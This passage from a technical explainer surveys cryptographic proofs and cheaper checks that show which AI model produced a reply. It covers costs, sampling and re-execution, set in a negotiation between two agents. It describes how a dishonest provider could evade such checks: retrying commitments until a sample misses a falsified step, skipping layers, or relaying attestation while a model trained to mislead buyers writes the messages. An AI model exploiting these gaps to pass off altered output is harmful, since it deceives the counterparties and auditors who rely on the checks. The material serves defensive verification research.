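As before, the weight commitment has to come from a source other than B. Another reason for this is that Sable's protection against wrapping relies on every weight lying between −127 and 127, which the proof doesn't check. A confirms the range when it recomputes the commitment from Alibaba's download. A company with secret weights could commit to larger numbers and might then be able to forge results. Solberg describes a one-time proof that would rule this out but has not built it.

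Finally, the proof covers the integer model, which may not behave exactly like the original Qwen that A's firm tested. The two score similarly on standard benchmarks, but those measure knowledge and mathematics, not whether a model stays honest under pressure in a negotiation. If A cares about that honesty, its firm should repeat the tests on the integer version.

### What machine-checked proofs add

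Security arguments for such protocols are long, and one overlooked case can invalidate them. Some teams therefore write them in Lean, a programming language whose core program checks every step of a mathematical proof. Anthropic and its academic partners did so for FlashProve. According to Solberg, their Lean proofs show that FlashProve rejects false statements, accepts honest proofs, and reveals nothing beyond the statement being proved. Solberg says this work remains to be done for Sable, where it would settle the doubt about the folded columns.

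Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar exercise at the company Succinct. Succinct's new tool for adding zero-knowledge to existing proof systems relies on thirty pages of new arguments, and Anthropic's Claude helped formalize the main theorems in Lean. Dalal concluded that the formalization gave strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions. It can't show that the assumptions are true, so a Lean proof that relied on BLAKE3 being secure would still be valid if BLAKE3 turned out to be weak.

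The theorem also has to mean what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It also reports that, of 290 recent OpenAI mathematics papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Someone also has to compile the code, and Lean's core has had a bug that undermined its guarantees. An auditor working for A should therefore compile the proof and read its final theorem closely, especially its definitions of a valid reply and an acceptable proof.

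Most of these theorems describe the protocol on paper, not the program that A runs. FlashProve's programs have been through only ordinary tests, so the code could lack a range check without the Lean proof revealing it. Song narrows this gap by including versions of the verifier that run inside Lean. However, the fast verifier that customers would use is a separate Rust program, and A would still have to trust that it makes the same checks. Song also labels each technical claim as proved on paper, checked in Lean, assumed, measured, estimated or still open.

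## What cryptographic proofs cost, from small models to the largest

A proof of inference requires far more computation from B than an attestation does, which for years was the usual reason for calling proofs impractical for large models. The computation required fell sharply in 2026. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a 4,096-token text from Qwen2.5-32B, which is as long as the whole negotiation. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. Whether B can afford proofs depends on how much text each one has to cover and how many replies need one.

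### Why older estimates ran to weeks

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, which proved one pass of a Llama model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. The proof took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) on an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU. But *TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a statistical check that needs less computation, estimates that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 days to validate.

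zkLLM's own timings seem to explain both numbers. Besides the 803 seconds of proving, zkLLM needs 986 seconds to commit to the weights. Multiplying 986 seconds by 2,000 gives 22.8 days, and multiplying 803 seconds by 2,000 gives 18.6 days. If the estimate came about this way, it charges a one-time commitment to every token and counts the prover's work as the verifier's. It also assumes a new proof for each token. One pass can cover every position in a finished text, so at zkLLM's speed 2,000 tokens would take about 13 minutes, plus 16 minutes once for the commitment.

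A 2025 preprint cited in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take about three and a half days, though nobody would use just one core for a reply that long.

Most early progress was on much smaller models. In 2025, Qu and colleagues proved an inference of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core server. They didn't state the length of the text. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a 2026 survey of such systems, Xia, Xu and Wang infer from the size of the matrices that it was 32 tokens.

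DeepProve (2026) extended proofs from single passes through a model to whole generated texts. Xia and colleagues report that it proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3 270M, without a GPU. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. But both models have less than a hundredth as many weights as Qwen2.5-32B.

Sable closed that gap. Solberg compares systems of different sizes by dividing the proving time by the number of weights and tokens. For every billion weights and thousand tokens, zkLLM takes about 30 seconds and Sable takes 0.5 to 0.75 seconds. Newer hardware accounts for part of the difference, since Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's. Sable's task is also easier because it doesn't hide the weights.

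### What the headline figures count

The published speeds look more comparable than they are:

| System and model | Hardware | Reported proving speed | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2 13B | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One pass of the model |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 16-core CPU server | 21.8 seconds, probably for 32 tokens | One pass of the model |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 270M | CPU server | 86 tokens per minute | A whole generated text |
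| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | A whole reply, with sampling and the stopping rule |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 GPU | About 111 tokens per second | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens per second | Inference in a window of up to 16,000 tokens |

FlashProve's figure is the easiest to misread. Llama 4 Maverick is by far the largest model in the table, but it is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights. FlashProve processes 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens per second, but almost all of those tokens are input. Under the default setting, the 24 proofs confirm 24 output tokens, or about one every nine seconds.

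FlashProve is slower when it has only one request to prove. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way to check inference whose title happens to match the model's name, cites FlashProve as taking 58.8 seconds to prove a single token after a 1,024-token prompt and about 21 seconds to check the proof. With the looser optional test, the same work covers a whole stored reply. But neither setting would help agent A with a 4,096-token negotiation, because Anthropic's published results stop at 1,024 tokens.

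Attestable, a start-up, announced its product and $20 million of funding in August 2026. Its 53 tokens per second works out to about 0.6 seconds per thousand tokens for each billion weights, if every token uses all 31 billion weights. That speed is believable because Sable's rate is similar, and so is FlashProve's when counting only the weights each token uses. However, noze reports that the company calls its benchmarks alpha results, hasn't named its proof system and has released nothing that outsiders can rerun. A shouldn't accept such a proof until its auditor can read the program that checks it.

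zkLLM, zkGPT and FlashProve hide the model's weights, but Sable doesn't. Xia and colleagues warn that the published performance figures are not directly comparable, because the tests also used different security levels, number formats and input lengths.

Even the multiples of inference time use different baselines. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens in Solberg's own serving program for the integer model. The multiple is about 90 against SGLang with 8-bit floating-point weights, which reads prompts faster. Song cites a multiple of 71 to 93 for FlashProve, which compares proving time per GPU with the time a server with eight H100s takes to read the prompt. The two systems therefore have similar overheads compared with fast commercial software.

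The multiple also depends on how much of the text the model generated. Solberg's tests used long prompts followed by only 16 generated tokens. A model processes a prompt faster than it generates text of the same length, because it handles many prompt tokens together but generates tokens one at a time. The proof takes about as long for prompt text as for generated text.

Suppose B's last message is 512 tokens long and brings the negotiation to 4,096 tokens. At Solberg's speeds, that message takes about 2.3 seconds of GPU time on a server handling 32 conversations at once, and the proof takes about 40 times as long. If the server is handling only this conversation, the message takes about 20 seconds, and the proof takes less than five times as long. B pays the same 6.4 cents in both cases.

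### Why the proof is slower than the model

Xia and colleagues attribute the overhead to the arithmetic and the amount of data. A GPU runs a language model mainly on its tensor cores, circuits built to multiply low-precision matrices. Proofs require exact arithmetic in a finite field, and until very recently provers did not use tensor cores. The prover also has to encode and hash every intermediate value, most of which ordinary inference discards immediately.

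Better programming could still make proofs faster. Before building Sable, Solberg estimated from hardware speeds that a 4,096-token proof should take about 38 seconds. The finished prover takes 2.45 times as long, partly because thousands of small steps in each layer leave most of the GPU idle. At 16,384 tokens, where the steps are larger, it takes 1.56 times as long as estimated. Solberg meant the estimate to be accurate only to within a factor of two, but it suggests that tuning the same design won't make proofs ten times faster.

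Specialized chips might do more, but there is little evidence yet. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 accelerators for cryptographic proofs, of which only three were tested on a machine-learning model, and all three tests used image-recognition networks.

Using fewer weights per token shortens proving time only slightly. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, uses about a tenth of its weights for each token, but Sable still needs 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, only 8% less than for Qwen2.5-32B. The proof has to cover the commitment to all the weights, and using fewer experts doesn't reduce the work for attention. Proving several texts together spreads the work on the weights across them. Four texts of 4,096 tokens take 182 seconds with this model, little more than twice as long as one.

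### File sizes, checking and memory

Agent A has to download the proof. Sable's proof for the 4,096-token negotiation is about 141 megabytes, while the text would fill less than 20 kilobytes. The download takes about 11 seconds on a 100-megabit connection. Solberg tested three models and three text sizes, and the proofs ranged from 111 to 500 megabytes. FlashProve's proof is 18.8 megabytes per request, and Attestable reports between 4.6 and 8.3 megabytes.

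zkLLM's proofs are smaller than 200 kilobytes because it commits to numbers with elliptic curves, the kind of mathematics behind many digital signatures. Those commitments need very large numbers, of about 256 bits, which slow the prover down. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions, which allow smaller numbers and should also withstand a quantum computer. The price is a larger file. More than half of Sable's consists of the data that A needs to check the randomly chosen positions.

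B could shrink the file through recursion, which means proving that the original proof passes all of the verifier's checks and sending only the second proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursion to a converted DeepSeek model, ZK-DeepSeek, and produces proofs of constant size regardless of the size of the computation. Its abstract describes the system as efficient but gives no proving time, so ZK-DeepSeek doesn't yet show that small proofs of large models are practical to generate. Solberg estimates that the hashing part of a recursive proof would add about 6% to Sable's proving time at 4,096 tokens, but the other parts are unfinished.

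A needs 18.8 seconds on one processor core to check Sable's proof of the negotiation. The largest proof, for 16,384 tokens of Qwen3-32B, takes 56 seconds. Most of this time is spent in parts of the verifier written in Python, which is slow for this work. Solberg expects a fully compiled version to finish in a few seconds. A can therefore check a proof on an ordinary laptop, but checking one after every message would cause noticeable delays.

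B needs a bigger machine. For the 4,096-token proof, Sable uses about 40 gigabytes of GPU memory, which would fit on B's H100, and 108 gigabytes of ordinary server memory. At 16,384 tokens, the server memory rises to 188 gigabytes. FlashProve needs about 260 gigabytes. The first Sable proof on a new machine takes about 25 minutes because the software must compile its GPU programs.

For a closed model, FlashProve's hiding commitment must also be replaced after a limited number of requests. Pogorelec reports a limit of roughly 16 million, which corresponds to 688,127 batches of 24. A service with a million requests a day would reach it in about 16 days, or sooner if some batches were not full. An auditor would then have to confirm that the new commitment contains the same weights.

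### What B gives up by serving the integer model

The integer version of Qwen, which Sable requires B to serve, is about as fast as the 16-bit original. With 32 conversations at once, Solberg's program produced 213 tokens per second, counting the time to read the prompts. The ordinary 16-bit model produced 196 in SGLang on the same GPU, and an 8-bit version produced 366. Switching to the integer version therefore doesn't reduce B's throughput if it was serving the 16-bit model, but reduces it by about 40% if it was already using 8 bits.

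The loss of quality is harder to judge. Solberg compared several versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Version | Excess perplexity over the 16-bit model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | None | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer, not provable | 1.6% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

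Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Sable's version scores noticeably worse than the two common 8-bit versions, but loses only 1.4 points on MMLU and 0.6 on GSM8K. A buyer who cares about correct answers could probably accept that.

Solberg's results for the newer Qwen3-32B are less reassuring about its behavior. On the same mathematics problems, the integer version began 527 of its 1,319 answers with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 for the 16-bit original. The overall score fell by only 1.7 points, so a test that counted correct answers would have missed most of the change. Nobody has tested whether the integer version of B's model also bargains differently.

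Storing two of the quantities used in attention with 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B. But Solberg estimates that a provable version of this change would lengthen the proof by 30% at 4,096 tokens and by 68% at 16,384.

FlashProve's integer model chooses a different token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The figure for Sable's Qwen2.5-32B is 13.7%, but the models and texts differ, so the lower rates don't show that FlashProve's conversion is better. Anthropic published no scores on tasks such as MMLU.

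### The bill for the deal with B

Solberg's 4,096-token test gives a common basis for comparing proofs with attestation. Running the model took 1.86 seconds of GPU time. At Solberg's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is about 0.13 cents. Each kind of evidence adds to it as follows:

| Evidence | Extra GPU time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with well-tuned software, 1 to 3% | 0.02 to 0.06 seconds | 0.001 to 0.004 cents |
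| Attestation with ordinary vLLM, about 12% | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 cents |
| One Sable proof | 92.5 seconds | 6.4 cents |

At the text sizes Solberg tested with this model, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as inference. A proof therefore adds roughly 1,400 to 5,000 times as much overhead as an attestation with well-tuned software. If B runs vLLM as released, the factor is closer to 400. These comparisons are rough because the attestation percentages come from different models and more expensive GPUs.

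For a single deal, the factor matters less than the absolute cost, which is a few cents. Using an attestation instead of a proof saves B about 6 cents of GPU time, but it requires a confidential GPU, and somebody on A's side has to read and rebuild B's software image. An hour of that person's time would cost as much as hundreds of proofs. Proofs also require A's auditor to examine the verifier and the conversion program, but one audit covers every agent that uses Sable, whatever else is on its server.

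The cost grows if A wants proofs for several messages, because each proof has to include the conversation so far. Suppose A and B exchange eight messages each, all of 256 tokens. B's first proof covers 512 tokens, its second covers 1,024, and its eighth covers all 4,096. The eight proofs cover 18,432 tokens in total. At Sable's per-token rate for the longest proof, they would take about seven minutes and cost 29 cents. The true cost would be somewhat higher, because the work on the weights doesn't shrink for short texts.

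A can avoid most of this by asking B to restate the price, delivery date and penalty in its final message. One proof then covers all the terms and costs 6.4 cents. A can wait to accept until B has made the proof and A has downloaded and checked it, which takes about two minutes in total.

### What "impractical at frontier scale" still means

The number of weights is no longer the main obstacle. FlashProve has produced proofs for a model with 400 billion weights on one GPU, although Constantin still calls it "intermediate progress" (*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026). Proofs remain impractical for every reply from a large service, for very long texts, and for closed models with hidden reasoning.

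A service that answers a million requests a day, each the size of Solberg's test, would need about 22 GPUs to run the model. Attestation would add one GPU with well-tuned software or three with ordinary vLLM. Proving every reply would add about 1,070 GPUs and cost $64,000 a day. Proving replies in groups of four would reduce this to about 730 GPUs and $44,000 a day. Even with grouping, the service would have to deliver or store more than 50 terabytes of proofs each day. Customers would rarely look at this evidence, so few would pay 35 to 50 times the price of the computation for it.

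The model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Sable takes 398 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens, but 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens each. A text of 32,768 tokens needs more than the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory.

If memory were not a limit and the same pattern of growth held, a proof for a 131,000-token text would take nearly four hours and cost about $10. A million tokens would take nine days, so an estimate of weeks per reply is not absurd for an agent that reads a large collection of documents. Solberg notes that some current models restrict most of their layers to recent tokens, which would remove most of this time and expense.

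Many models write private reasoning before they reply, and the proof has to cover that reasoning because the reply depends on it. If B's model reasoned for 12,000 tokens before its final message, the text would grow to about 16,000 tokens, and the Sable proof would take more than six minutes and cost 28 cents. A would also need to see the reasoning, which might include secrets such as the lowest price the seller will take. FlashProve can hide weights, but its published results cover only short texts. Song's design covers hidden reasoning by proving a random part of the computation, which gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

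Some uses don't need a proof of every reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could support internal security and help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. An inspector could choose a thousand 4,096-token replies from an open 32-billion-weight model and have them all proved for about $64. The inspector could afford to pay much more for a closed frontier model, but would still need a system that keeps the weights secret and handles replies of realistic length.

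## Cheaper checks that prove a sample or repeat the computation

At the text sizes Solberg tested, a full proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so researchers have looked for evidence that takes less computation and still doesn't depend on a chip. Some systems prove only a random sample, either of the steps behind one reply or of all the replies a provider sends. Others have someone rerun the model. Most of these methods expose a provider that cheats routinely, but agent A also needs to know whether they would expose agent B altering only the message about the penalty.

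### Sampling inside one reply

B first commits to the intermediate values of the run. A then picks parts of the run at random, and B has to prove or reveal only those. If a share s of the run is wrong and A checks k random parts, the probability that at least one check hits a wrong part is

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Share of the run that is wrong | Caught with 10 checks | Caught with 100 checks | Checks needed for 99% |
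|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost certainly | 7 |
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | 44 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 4,603 |

If a provider substitutes a smaller model, nearly every step will be wrong, so a few checks are enough to catch it. But a provider that runs the right model and falsifies one step near the end has a good chance of passing even a hundred checks.

B must not be able to predict the sample before it commits. With the Fiat–Shamir method, a hash of the commitment picks the sample, so B could falsify a step and keep changing its commitment in private until the sample misses that step. A full proof can withstand such retries, but a small sample can't. *Seal, Then Sample* measured this attack on GPT-2, where each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

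The simplest remedy is for A to send a random number after B has committed. A public source of random numbers would also work, if B can't choose which of its numbers to use. B must also be limited to one commitment per request, or it could register many and continue with whichever one the sample misses.

The alternative is to use a sample large enough that retrying is very unlikely to succeed. In FlashProve-Next, Song draws 105 samples from each of three categories: the work on the input, the work on the generated text, and the choice of tokens. If half of a category is wrong, all 105 samples miss the errors with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once would be only about 2⁻⁴¹.

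### How much cheating each system lets through

In the fastest design, the provider reveals some of the values from a run instead of proving anything about them. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider puts all the internal values of a run into hash trees. The verifier picks one value in the output layer, and the provider reveals it along with the values and weights that produced it. The verifier recomputes the chosen value, picks one of the values that fed into it, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input.

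The check follows a path because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. Checking one random value would often test an early layer, where a substitute model's values are close to the original's.

For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run on the same computer. The verifier's check took 12 milliseconds. The evidence is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it reveals some of the weights.

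The faster check gives a much weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues showed that their test distinguishes Llama-2-7B from its chat version, whose weights are very similar. None of their attempts to forge internal values for a false output matched the real model, but they could test only the attacks they thought of. If B alters one value in a layer with N values, a single path detects it with probability 1/N at most. For instance, B could raise the final score of one token. Qwen's table has 152,064 tokens, so a path that starts from a random token would almost never expose the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave protecting language models against arbitrary cheating as an open problem.

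*Seal, Then Sample* describes a system that proves a sample of the model's computation. The system divides an integer version of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, most about half a layer each. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, then proves the first chunk, the last chunk and three random ones. The proof took 1,259 seconds on a server with two terabytes of memory, and checking it took 46 seconds. The text was at most eight tokens long, and running the integer model took roughly 13 hours.

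Proving three random chunks out of 161 gives a 1.9% chance of catching a single false one. If the provider falsifies one chunk in every reply, it takes 37 audits to have a 50% chance of catching it and 160 to have a 95% chance. Proving 20 random chunks would raise the chance per audit to 12%. The system can also prove several requests together, which cut the proving work per request by a factor of 6.5 for twelve requests to a small model. But the twelve requests share one sample, so a cheating provider faces one random check instead of twelve.

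Song aimed to leave ordinary floating-point serving unchanged. While the model runs, added software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step. For each sampled step, the proof recomputes the output from B's recorded input and checks that the recorded output is within the rounding error allowed for that operation. Each check starts from that step's recorded input, so rounding differences don't build up over the layers. In a calibration on five models, the checks rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed matrix blocks.

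Providers would still have to make some changes to how they serve models. A default setting in PyTorch, the software under many AI services, exceeded the permitted rounding error by up to 39 times on prompts, so a provider would have to switch it off. FlashProve-Next also needs its own rule for choosing tokens, which reduced generation speed by 4 to 7% on a small model.

By default, FlashProve-Next accepts a reply even if just under half of the computation in each category is wrong, or just under half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Song argues that the usual ways to save money cause more errors than that. Rounding the weights to 4 bits put 68% of the computation outside the permitted error, and the share rose to 100% when Song also counted steps that depend on a wrong one. A provider can lower the limit from just under half to 10%, but the proof then needs 2,073 samples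 instead of 315 and takes about 6.6 times as long.

Song also found a loophole that lets a provider skip a layer and record zeros as its input. The correct output for zeros is zero, so the checks on that layer pass. In one test, skipping half the layers saved 38% of the computation, but the original accounting counted only 0.01% as wrong. The new accounting also goes three levels back from each step. Song gives two figures for the share that the new accounting counts as wrong, 38% in one place and 98.7% in another. Only the second would exceed the default limit.

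| System | Largest full test | Time to produce the evidence | Cheating that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | One false value in a layer of 4,096 escapes a single path at least 99.98% of the time |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B, up to 8 tokens | 1,259 seconds | One false chunk escapes 98.1% of the time |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 152 tokens | 3,878 seconds | Just under half of each category always passes |

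FlashProve-Next is still slow. Its full test took over an hour on a consumer GPU, for a model with less than a fiftieth as many weights as Qwen2.5-32B. A newer version with 153 samples took 450 seconds on a larger GPU, but Song has not finished the argument that it keeps the weights and prompts secret. For a model with public weights, Sable fully proves a much longer text in less time.

None of these samples would protect A's penalty clause, because B can run the genuine model and then change "ten" to "five" in one place, which each system would allow. Song says FlashProve-Next doesn't try to prevent small changes to the output.

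### Sampling across replies

A provider can instead prove only a sample of its replies, each in full. Suppose an auditor picks 1% of B's replies at random, after B has sent them, and demands a full proof of each. If B substituted another model in 1,000 replies, the auditor would miss all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The chance of catching B falls to 63% if it substituted 100 replies, and to 1% if it substituted one.

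For the service with a million replies a day, proving only 1% of them would cut the proving bill from $64,000 a day to $640. This works well against a host that substitutes a smaller model to save money, because the host must do it often for the saving to be worthwhile, and is then likely to be caught. But an owner who wants to mislead one buyer about one large contract can accept a 1% risk of being caught.

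A can raise that risk by choosing which messages to check. With every message, B sends a signed hash that covers the weight commitment, the settings, the full input and the reply. B has to produce a proof only if A objects to a message. The hash has already fixed the statement B must prove, so B can't switch to a different model or different instructions. The hash costs almost nothing, and a Sable proof of the disputed message costs 6.4 cents. If A demands a proof whenever B states a price, a date or a penalty, the chance of catching a substitution in those messages rises from 1% to nearly 100%.

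The weakness is that A has to request the proof. A may not suspect a misleading promise about delivery until the goods fail to arrive, so B must be able to produce the proof months later. With an integer model, B only has to keep the text, the settings and the random seed, because running the model again gives the same values. A system that checks a floating-point run has to keep the recorded values themselves. The parties also need a deadline after which a missing proof counts as a failed one. *Seal, Then Sample* lets a verifier demand the remaining chunks later using the same commitments, but its prototype has no rules for deadlines or storage.

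### What penalty makes honesty pay

Let g be what B's owner gains by cheating on one reply, p the probability of getting caught, and L the penalty. If the owner keeps the gain either way, cheating doesn't pay as long as

p × L > g, or L > g/p

A reply the size of Solberg's test costs about 0.13 cents to compute, so using a smaller model saves less than that. If A checks 1% of replies, a penalty of 13 cents for each false reply caught is enough to remove the profit. But misleading A about a delivery might be worth $500. To remove that profit with 1% of messages checked, the penalty would have to exceed $50,000, which few sellers of office supplies would agree to. It would have to exceed only $1,000 if A checked half of all such messages, or $500 if A checked every one.

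The owner could also disappear instead of paying, so a neutral party would have to hold the money in advance. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that customers could pay only for results that pass a check. Withholding payment deters a host that wants to save on computation, but not an owner who could gain far more than the fee.

Large penalties also require a test that almost never flags an honest provider. An honest B can nearly always prove a reply from an integer model. Statistical tests are less suitable because their thresholds must allow some false alarms. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Karvonen and colleagues use for some of their results, one flagged batch could justify a closer look but not a $50,000 fine.

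### Running the model again

Re-execution costs much less than a proof if A's firm can hold Qwen's weights. The verifier feeds the finished text through the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it, according to Karvonen and colleagues. For a 4,096-token text, this should cost no more than Solberg's run, which cost 0.13 cents. However, it is difficult to tell B's legitimate rounding differences from cheating.

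Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, does this with a shared random seed. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, A can add exactly the same noise. A calculates how far the total for each token B sent falls below the highest total in A's own run. The result is zero if both sides chose the same token. If A's run gives "ten" a total of 14.2 and "five" a total of 9.1, but B sent "five", the gap is 5.1. In the earlier example where "know" and "have" changed places, rounding moved the gap between them by only about 0.12.

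A averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold measured on honest runs. Within 300 tokens, a randomly chosen batch of text from a 4-bit model scored worse than one from the original model more than 99.9% of the time, so B's 512-token message would be long enough for this test. B doesn't have to compute or send anything extra, and with greedy decoding A doesn't need a seed.

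Smaller deviations take more text to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every deviation tested, including a slight increase in sampling randomness. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that slight increase was hard to detect when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, because the threshold had to allow for differences between the GPUs.

An average could hide one altered word among 512, but A can also check each gap individually, and a gap of 5.1, the size of the penalty, would stand out. Re-execution has this advantage over sampled proofs because it covers every token. The check would miss an altered word only if the model was nearly undecided between that word and the original, and in that case rounding alone could have given B the same result.

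Activation fingerprints need even less text. With each reply, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal values, typically 5 to 20 bytes per token, and the verifier compares it with its own run. TopLoc, for example, records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values in the last layer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TopLoc misses small changes such as quantization because it uses a single threshold for all models. Their method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the values by random projection and detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. But fingerprints leave out the sampling step, so they can't show that the model chose B's words.

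All these methods need a checker who has the weights and can see the full input. For a closed model, only the company or an auditor it admits can fill that role. For Qwen, A's firm can run the check itself, but if it rents a GPU to do so, it shouldn't rent from the company that hosts B.

### Two servers and a referee

A buyer without a suitable GPU could pay two hosts to run the same model on the same input. If they return different replies, refereed delegation identifies the wrong one without running the whole model again. In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, each host lists every value from its run in a fixed order and commits to the list. The referee asks both hosts for the middle entry, which includes a hash of everything before it. If the entries match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is at or before the middle. The referee keeps halving the range, so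 a run with a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds.

At the end, the hosts agree on everything up to one step and disagree about its result. The referee takes the inputs, opens the weights for that step from the public commitment, and does the calculation. Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, settle disputes in a similar way.

Honest hosts must get identical results, so they need an integer model or matching hardware with fixed kernels. If both hosts buy their "Qwen2.5-32B" from the same dishonest supplier, they will agree on the wrong answer and no dispute will arise. In the deal with B, the second host would also have to see B's private instructions.

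### Checks that come with private inference

Some systems let a customer use a model without showing the provider the prompt. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, point out that such a system can also hide test tokens. The customer inserts three of them at random positions in the encrypted prompt and arranges the attention so that they and the real prompt can't affect each other. A public table lists the genuine model's scores for many such triples, and the customer checks the returned scores against it.

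The provider can't give the test tokens special treatment because it doesn't know where they are. With a 100-token prompt, its chance of guessing all three positions is about 1 in 177,000. On the scale Pal and colleagues use, honest runs differed from each other by at most 11. Models rounded to 8 bits differed from the originals by at least 3,499, and even a single step of further training produced a difference of at least 471.

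A provider can still leave out part of the prompt and hope that part contains none of the test tokens. If it drops one random token of the 103, it passes 97% of the time but saves almost no computation. If it drops half, it passes about 12% of the time for each generated token, so a whole reply would almost certainly expose it.

The test adds little time to private inference, but private inference is itself slow. Pal and colleagues report that one version, which adds noise, is about 15 times faster than zkLLM for one pass of Llama-2-7B. Sable is faster than zkLLM by a larger factor, so a customer who doesn't need privacy would probably do better with a proof.

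In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) use two servers to make private inference faster. Neither server learns the client's prompt, and the client checks the result with data that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. The protocol tolerates cheating by both servers as long as they don't work together, whereas refereed delegation needs one honest server. The servers do no more computation than ordinary inference requires, and the protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than the earlier private system that Pal and colleagues used for their comparison. For Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 megabytes instead of 140 gigabytes.

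*Maverick* needs only one server, which does the matrix multiplications while the client does the rest of the model's work, including attention. The client checks each product with an old shortcut. Suppose the server returns (19, 43) as the product of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the vector (5, 7). The client picks random numbers, say 2 and 3, and combines the answer into 2 × 19 + 3 × 43 = 167. Combining the rows of the matrix with the same numbers gives (11, 16), and 11 × 5 + 16 × 7 is also 167, so the answer passes. A false answer of (19, 44) would have given 170 and failed.

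Combining all the rows of a large matrix takes as much work as multiplying by it, so Maverick prepares an error-correcting version of each public weight matrix in advance. This spreads any error over many places, so combining a few random rows is enough to find it. With this method, a laptop without a separate graphics processor could use the 400-billion-weight Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens per second over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

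These methods suit a customer who sends its own prompt to a host. B's owner could use them to make sure the hosting company runs the real Qwen. A can't hide its offers from B, because B has to read them. B's owner could pass on the results of its own hidden-token test, but that wouldn't help much, because the correct scores are public and the owner could have copied them from the table. With Maverick, A could check the computation itself only if B revealed its full instructions.

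### What replaces trust in the chip

| Method | Who needs the weights | What A has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled proofs and opened paths | The provider | B can't predict the sample, and cheating spoils enough of the run for the sample to hit it. |
| Full proofs on dispute | The provider | A objects to the right messages, and B loses more by failing to answer than it gained. |
| Token-DiFR and activation fingerprints | The verifier or someone it trusts | The verifier's own run is genuine, and honest runs stay within the range measured beforehand. |
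| Refereed delegation | Both servers | At least one server is honest. |
| Hidden test tokens | The provider and whoever makes the table of scores | The encryption hides the test tokens, and the table is correct. |
| Gupta and colleagues' protocol | Both servers | The servers don't collude, and the model's owner published correct data. |
| Maverick | The server and whoever prepares the matrices | The prepared matrices are correct, which anyone can confirm from the public weights. |

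## Tying the evidence to the message or action

An attestation or a proof can be valid even though the message agent A received came from somewhere else. Suppose B's owner keeps two servers. One runs Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in a genuine enclave, and the other runs a model trained to mislead buyers. When A sends its nonce, B forwards it to the first server and returns the quote. Every check succeeds, and then the second server writes all of B's messages. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposed protocol for attesting client programs, calls this a relay attack. A replay attack instead reuses old evidence, which A's fresh nonce already prevents for the quote.

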